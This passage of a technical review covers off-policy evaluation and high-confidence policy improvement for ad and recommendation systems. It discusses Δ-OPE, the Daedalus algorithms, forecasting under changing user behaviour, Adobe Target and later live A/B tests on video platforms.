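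Jeunen and Ustimenko developed this idea for recommendation. For single decisions, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, estimate the difference between a target policy π_t and a production policy π_p from data collected under a third policy π_0:

(1/n) Σ [(π_t(a|x) − π_p(a|x)) / π_0(a|x)] × r

This equals the difference between the two ordinary importance-sampling estimates. The improvement is in the confidence interval, because

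Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

When two policies tend to choose the same ads, the same lucky or unlucky clicks affect both estimates and largely cancel.

The first bank's data illustrate the size of the effect. With 10,000 separate visits and a 5 percent click rate, each policy's estimate has a standard error of about 0.0053. Treating the two estimates as independent would give a standard error of 0.0075 for their difference. If the policies prefer the same offer for 90 percent of visitors, the correct standard error is about 0.0023. Once they agree on more than about half of visitors, the data give a more precise estimate of the difference than of either policy's performance.

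Jeunen and Ustimenko also subtract a constant from every reward, which leaves the expected estimate unchanged and, with the right constant, reduces its variance. In simulations with 5 to 15 possible actions, their estimators gave narrower intervals and detected a true difference more often than separate estimates did. In another simulation, with continuous actions and a true difference of 0.005, the separate intervals overlapped in every setting, so comparing them never detected the difference.

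They then trained two policies for a short-video platform with over 160 million monthly users. One maximised a lower bound on its own value, and the other a lower bound on its improvement over the production policy. In separate two-week A/B tests against production, the first raised the target metric by between 0.04 and 0.27 percent and the second by between 0.14 and 0.32 percent. These intervals overlap, and the second test had more than twice as many users, so the live results don't establish that the second policy was better than the first. For much the same reason, the banks' plots don't establish whether FQI or greedy was better.

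The Adobe team could have made a similar calculation for whole trajectories. For each user in the test set, it would subtract the greedy policy's importance-weighted return from FQI's:

D = Σ γ^(t−1) r_t × (FQI's weight up to visit t − the greedy policy's weight up to visit t)

A t-test or BCa bound on the average of D would then test whether FQI had the higher discounted return. The capped inequality would need changes, because it requires non-negative values and D is negative whenever a click favours the greedy policy. Koul, Phielipp and Fern (2022), in *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence*, still found little work that directly evaluated the quality of confidence values for such comparisons between sequential policies, and the methods they tested left considerable room for improvement.

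Recent work applies the same idea to live tests. In *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods*, Jeunen (2026) proves that the usual estimate from an A/B test is a special case of the Δ-OPE estimator, in which the action is the choice of policy and the best constant is subtracted. The usual estimate does not account for whether the two policies would have shown the same ad. In *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, Jeunen (2026) uses the policies' probabilities to give less weight to visits where the policies agree, since those visits add noise without revealing a difference. The variance is never higher than with the usual estimate, though the supporting experiments are all simulations.

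For whole user histories, *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (Sakhi, Gilotte and Rohde, 2025) weights each reward by how likely the two policies were to produce the same sequence of actions up to that point. In simulations with single decisions and equal groups, its best estimator cut the variance by a factor of 19 when the policies were similar but only 1.1 when they were very different. Over long histories, even similar policies become unlikely to choose the same sequence, and the estimator reduces to the ordinary A/B comparison. It would have suited the banks' short histories well, but it needs data from users served by each of the two policies.

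## What else did a live system need?

Each bank test ended with one policy and a bound on its performance. A live site goes on collecting data after it adopts a policy, and its visitors and offers change, so it has to keep choosing new policies. Thomas and colleagues dealt with repeated policy updates in their ICML paper, which also introduced the terms "safe" and "semi-safe".

### One candidate, one test

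Their basic method takes a set of old trajectories, a baseline and an error rate δ, and returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found". It uses a fifth of the trajectories (the training set) to pick a single candidate policy, and the rest (the test set) to compute a lower bound on that candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the baseline, the site can adopt the candidate. Otherwise, the site keeps its current policy.

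Testing only one candidate keeps the error rate at δ. If the team tested two policies on the same data and adopted whichever passed, the error rate could reach 2δ, because either policy might pass by luck. Suppose a team tests twenty policies that are all worse than the baseline, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64 percent of the time. Tests on shared data are not independent, so the real figure could be lower or higher, but it is not guaranteed to stay at 5 percent.

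Since the candidate gets only one test, the algorithm searches for a policy that is likely to pass. For each policy in the search, it uses the training set to predict the lower bound that the larger test set would give. Among the policies predicted to pass, it picks the one with the best estimated performance. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

With few trajectories, this search tends to find policies that fit accidents in the training set and then fail the test. The remedy is to stay close to the initial policy π₀ by considering only mixtures:

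μ(a|s) = απ(a|s) + (1 − α)π₀(a|s)

If the initial policy shows an ad with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the new policy must show it with a probability between 0.2 and 0.7. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of the training set and checking the result on the rest. Mixing also limits the importance weights. With two equally likely ads and twenty visits, the largest possible weight falls from about a million to about 3,300 when α is 0.5.

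### Daedalus

The repeating version is called Daedalus, after the mythical father who told Icarus to be careful. It works as follows:

1. Start a list of accepted policies that contains only the initial policy.
2. Run the accepted policy with the best estimated performance until it has produced a fixed number of new trajectories.
3. Add a fifth of these to the training set and the rest to the test set.
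4. Pick one candidate from the training set and test it once on the test set.
5. If the candidate passes and its estimated performance beats that of every accepted policy, add it to the list and empty the test set.
6. Return to step 2.

The experiments keep the baseline fixed at the estimated performance of the initial policy. This suits a company that is reluctant to let an algorithm adjust a policy it already trusts, but it allows performance to fall from one update to the next. If the initial policy earns 0.076 clicks per user and its replacement earns 0.090, a third policy that earns 0.080 still counts as safe. In their 2020 review, Theocharous and colleagues write that a company should never deploy a policy with a worse LTV than the previous one. To guarantee that, the user would have to raise the baseline after each improvement, which the method permits.

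The δ guarantee applies to each round separately. The ICML paper limited the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds to 2δ, which cannot hold for every k because each round adds another chance of error. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the limit to min(1, kδ). For ten rounds at δ = 0.05, this raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.5. If the rounds were independent, the limit would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, but they share training data, and Thomas left open whether this lower figure holds.

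The correction matters because ad companies commonly retrain their policies every day, as the ICML paper notes. At δ = 0.05, the limit on the total error reaches 1 after twenty daily rounds, after which it guarantees nothing about the whole period. To keep the total error below 5 percent over a year of daily tests, a company would need a δ of about 0.00014 for each test. Both penalties in the capped inequality depend on ln(2/δ)/n, so only about 2.6 times as many trajectories per test would give the same bound. The t-test would need nearly five times as many, and it would rely on the normal approximation far out in the tail, where it is least reliable.

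Emptying the test set after each success wastes data, so a variant called Daedalus2 keeps the old test data and later tests use more trajectories. But the old data helped decide which policy ran next, and therefore which trajectories the next candidate learned from. Daedalus2 also uses the test data to estimate which accepted policy is best. Later candidates therefore depend on some of the data used to test them, which can bias the tests. Even with the capped inequality, Daedalus2 is strictly safe only until the first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues recommend it anyway, because they expect this bias to be small compared with the amount by which the inequality is overly conservative. They used Daedalus2 in all their experiments with repeated updating, but their theoretical analysis covers Daedalus.

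Repeated updating helped in the experiments. On mountain car with 200 trajectories, using either the t-test or BCa, the one-off method scored about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Daedalus2, which updates repeatedly, scored between 0.7 and 0.86. Its later trajectories came from better policies, which made it easier to evaluate policies that were better still.

The marketing study also used a simulator, this one built on data from a Fortune 20 company. In ten trials, no version of the method approved a policy worse than the baseline. Ten trials are too few to estimate the error rate well. If each trial had a 5 percent chance of such a mistake, all ten would still be free of mistakes 60 percent of the time. The mountain car results are more informative, with error rates below 0.6 percent over 100 trials.

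The marketing study needed surprisingly little data. In the 2020 review, Theocharous and colleagues report that BCa could guarantee an improvement with as few as 50 trajectories, 40 of them in the test set. They say that about 0.38 percent of simulated visits end in a click when the two classes of ads are equally likely. At that rate, forty users who make twenty visits each would produce about three clicks, from which BCa would have to estimate the whole distribution of the average. The capped inequality needed more data, but no more than about 3,000 trajectories. In the AAAI simulator study, it took 2 million trajectories to get a bound barely above the old policy's performance. The two studies involved different companies, and Daedalus2 looks for policies that are likely to pass, whereas the AAAI study evaluated a policy that another algorithm had already chosen.

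### When users change

Every bound described so far assumes that users will go on behaving as they did in the records. This holds in a simulator, where the rules for users' behavior stay fixed, but real users change. *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems* (Thomas, Theocharous, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2017), the team's main study of this problem, reported growing concern in industry that such changes made off-policy estimates invalid.

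They collected three years of data from the website of one Adobe customer. For simplicity, they evaluated the same policy that had collected the data, so every importance weight was 1. Performance rose substantially over the period and differed between the first 500 days and the second 500 (t-test, p < 0.005).

The measure was orders per visit instead of clicks, because a click that doesn't lead to a sale has no inherent benefit to the company. This addresses one weakness of the 2015 reward, which was that a policy could score well without selling anything. But the measure still divides by visits, so a policy gets no credit for bringing people back.

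A steady trend can invalidate a 95 percent guarantee. Suppose a policy's order rate falls evenly from 2 percent to 1 percent over three years, during which the site logs a million visits. The average is 1.5 percent, and the t-test gives a lower bound of about 1.48 percent, although the policy now achieves only 1 percent. Fresh samples from the same three years would give a bound that is too high almost every time, not 5 percent of the time. More visits would increase the error by moving the bound closer to 1.5 percent. The capped inequality has the same problem because it also bounds the past average.

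When performance rises, as it did for Adobe's customer, the bound is too low for the present and a good policy may fail the test. But a bad policy can also pass if the baseline is out of date. Suppose the initial policy had an order rate of 1 percent last year, and demand has since raised every policy's rate by half. A new policy that is 10 percent worse than the initial one now has a rate of 1.35 percent, well above the old baseline. Measuring both policies over the same period avoids this mistake.

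The 2017 proposal treated evaluation as forecasting. The method computes an importance-weighted return for each user in time order, groups these returns into short intervals, and fits a time-series model to predict the next value. The team used ARIMA, a standard family of models that predict a series from its recent values and forecast errors, often after replacing the values with the changes between them to remove a trend. They compared its root mean squared error with that of the usual method, which averages all past values.

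| Data | Average of the past | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car with simulated mechanical wear | 68.152 | 17.201 |
| Company 1, strong change | 0.006811 | 0.00334 |
| Company 2, mild change | 0.00029 | 0.000248 |
| Company 3, little change | 0.012 | 0.012 |

Forecasting halved the error for the first company, reduced it by about 14 percent for the second and made no difference for the third. Nobody knows the true performance on real data, so the team scored each prediction against the next importance-weighted estimate. The noise in those estimates adds to both methods' errors, so the table probably understates the relative advantage of forecasting. But each forecast is for only one step ahead, and a company that adopts a policy for a month needs to know how the policy will perform over the month.

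A forecast also has no guaranteed minimum. In their 2020 review, Theocharous and colleagues acknowledge that extending the high-confidence bounds to changing environments would require high-confidence forecasting, which is infeasible in complete generality. Past data can't limit future outcomes without some assumption about how the environment changes. In the review's example from a hotel and entertainment company, a new policy's estimated click rate fell from about 10 percent to nearly zero within days and then recovered. Forecasting reduced the error from 0.036 to 0.025.

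Later researchers have made more specific assumptions about change. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use recurring patterns such as weekdays, seasons and holidays. To estimate a policy's value next Saturday, for example, their method takes the logged Saturday visits and multiplies their importance weights by seven to make up for the six days it leaves out. A regression model then adjusts for changes that the weekly pattern doesn't explain. The estimate is biased to the extent that the model gets those changes wrong. Finer patterns reduce this bias but leave fewer matching visits, and a seasonal pattern requires data from the same season in the past.

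Shimizu and colleagues found that the method predicted future values more accurately than existing methods on synthetic and real recommendation data. But it deals with single decisions, and they judge it by mean squared error, so it improves the forecast without restoring the lower bound. *Statistical Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a January 2026 survey, still lists changing environments, which force companies to redesign and redeploy their systems, as one of two recurring reasons for the gap between research and practice.

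Frequent retraining on recent data is a simpler response, but it conflicts with the need for large test sets. The first bank's random traffic came to fewer than 700 visits a day, so a bound based on the past week would be loose. Using the past year's data would tighten the bound, but it might be out of date. Daedalus2 is especially exposed to this problem because it gains its advantage by keeping old test data.

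### Adobe Target

Adobe sells Adobe Target, which companies use to test and personalise their websites. In an October 2015 blog post, Adobe described a customer-lifetime value algorithm in Target that chose content likely to produce repeat conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the site's owner wants. The algorithm was one of several options, which also included a random forest. In March 2016, Adobe announced a "new" lifetime value algorithm that took all possible future interactions into account and worked better on sites with a higher share of returning visitors. In *Adobe Target Gains New Mobile, Data Science Capabilities*, Taft (2016) quoted a product manager who said that the most valuable conversion might come three, four or more visits into a customer's journey.

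These descriptions resemble the research and even use its language of trajectories and rewards. But neither the blog posts nor Taft's article mentions the papers, their authors, fitted Q-iteration or a lower bound on performance. They show that Adobe advertised a long-term algorithm, but not that it was the one from the papers or that it came with a guarantee. Theocharous and colleagues wrote in the workshop version that they used random forests because of the company's implementation constraints, which suggests that they had a practical system in mind, but their conference paper reports no live deployment.

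Adobe's current documentation describes a short-sighted system. *Random Forest algorithm* identifies random forest as the main algorithm in both of Target's automated personalisation features. Target first shows offers at random to collect data, then builds a model for each offer and shows the offer with the highest predicted success, such as the conversion rate. It keeps exploring with an epsilon-greedy rule. This is close to the greedy algorithm in the bank tests, and the page does not mention a lifetime value option. In an undated post on Adobe's user forum, *Automated Personalization not showing option to select optimization algorithm*, a customer asked whether Adobe had removed the choice of algorithm, but nobody replied. It is unclear whether Adobe withdrew the lifetime value algorithm, and if so, when or why.

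Before it uses a model, Target checks the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen visitor who converts above one who doesn't. AUC measures how well the model predicts behaviour, whereas the 2015 bounds measure how well a policy performs. A model can rank visitors accurately for each offer and still lead to the wrong offer, for instance if one offer's predictions are all too high. According to an undated Adobe datasheet, one of the two features refreshes its model every day to keep up with changing behaviour.

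### Live trials since then

Theocharous and colleagues, this time without Ghavamzadeh, opened their 2020 review by describing long-term recommendation systems as "in their infancy in the industry", nearly the same phrase they had used about the research in 2015. They wrote that Adobe Research had been implementing such systems for several uses, including ads. They also offered solutions to problems the 2015 papers had left aside, such as people tiring of recommendations and queues forming when a theme park sends everyone on the same route.

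The site also adds and removes offers, which is a particular problem for the lower bounds. The old policy never showed a new offer, so the logs contain no clicks on it, and the bound for a policy that relies on it may be far too low. The site has to show the offer to some people before it can evaluate such a policy.

Large video platforms have since tested long-term recommendation on live users. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a live A/B test with 40 million users that compared a reinforcement learning policy with a greedy one, a comparison the banks never ran live. The reinforcement learning policy increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 percent and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 percent. The policy accounted for rewards only until the end of a session, so the result doesn't show that it brought people back on later days.

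*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) comes closer to the Adobe team's goal, because its method estimates the value of the whole relationship between a viewer and a content creator. The first test ran on Kwai's live-streaming feed from July to October 2024, with 20 percent of users, more than 20 million people, in the treatment group. A second test, on Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December, found statistically significant increases of 0.131 percent in average watch time and 0.021 percent in weekly retention. The retention gain is roughly 20 more returning users in every 100,000, which only a very large test could detect.

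Both papers rely on A/B tests for their main evidence, not on a guaranteed minimum computed beforehand. Jeunen and Ustimenko's short-video trials combined the two approaches. An A/B test doesn't use importance weights, so long histories and new offers cause no special difficulty. But it exposes real users to the new policy before anyone knows how good it is, which the Adobe team wanted to avoid.

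The banks could have managed a live test if they were willing to accept some risk. At a click rate of 5 percent, a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent relative improvement needs about 120,000 visitors in each group. The first bank had around 190,000 visitors a month, so it could have finished in five or six weeks by sending half of them to the new policy. It could have used the offline bound first to rule out a policy that might do serious damage during the test.
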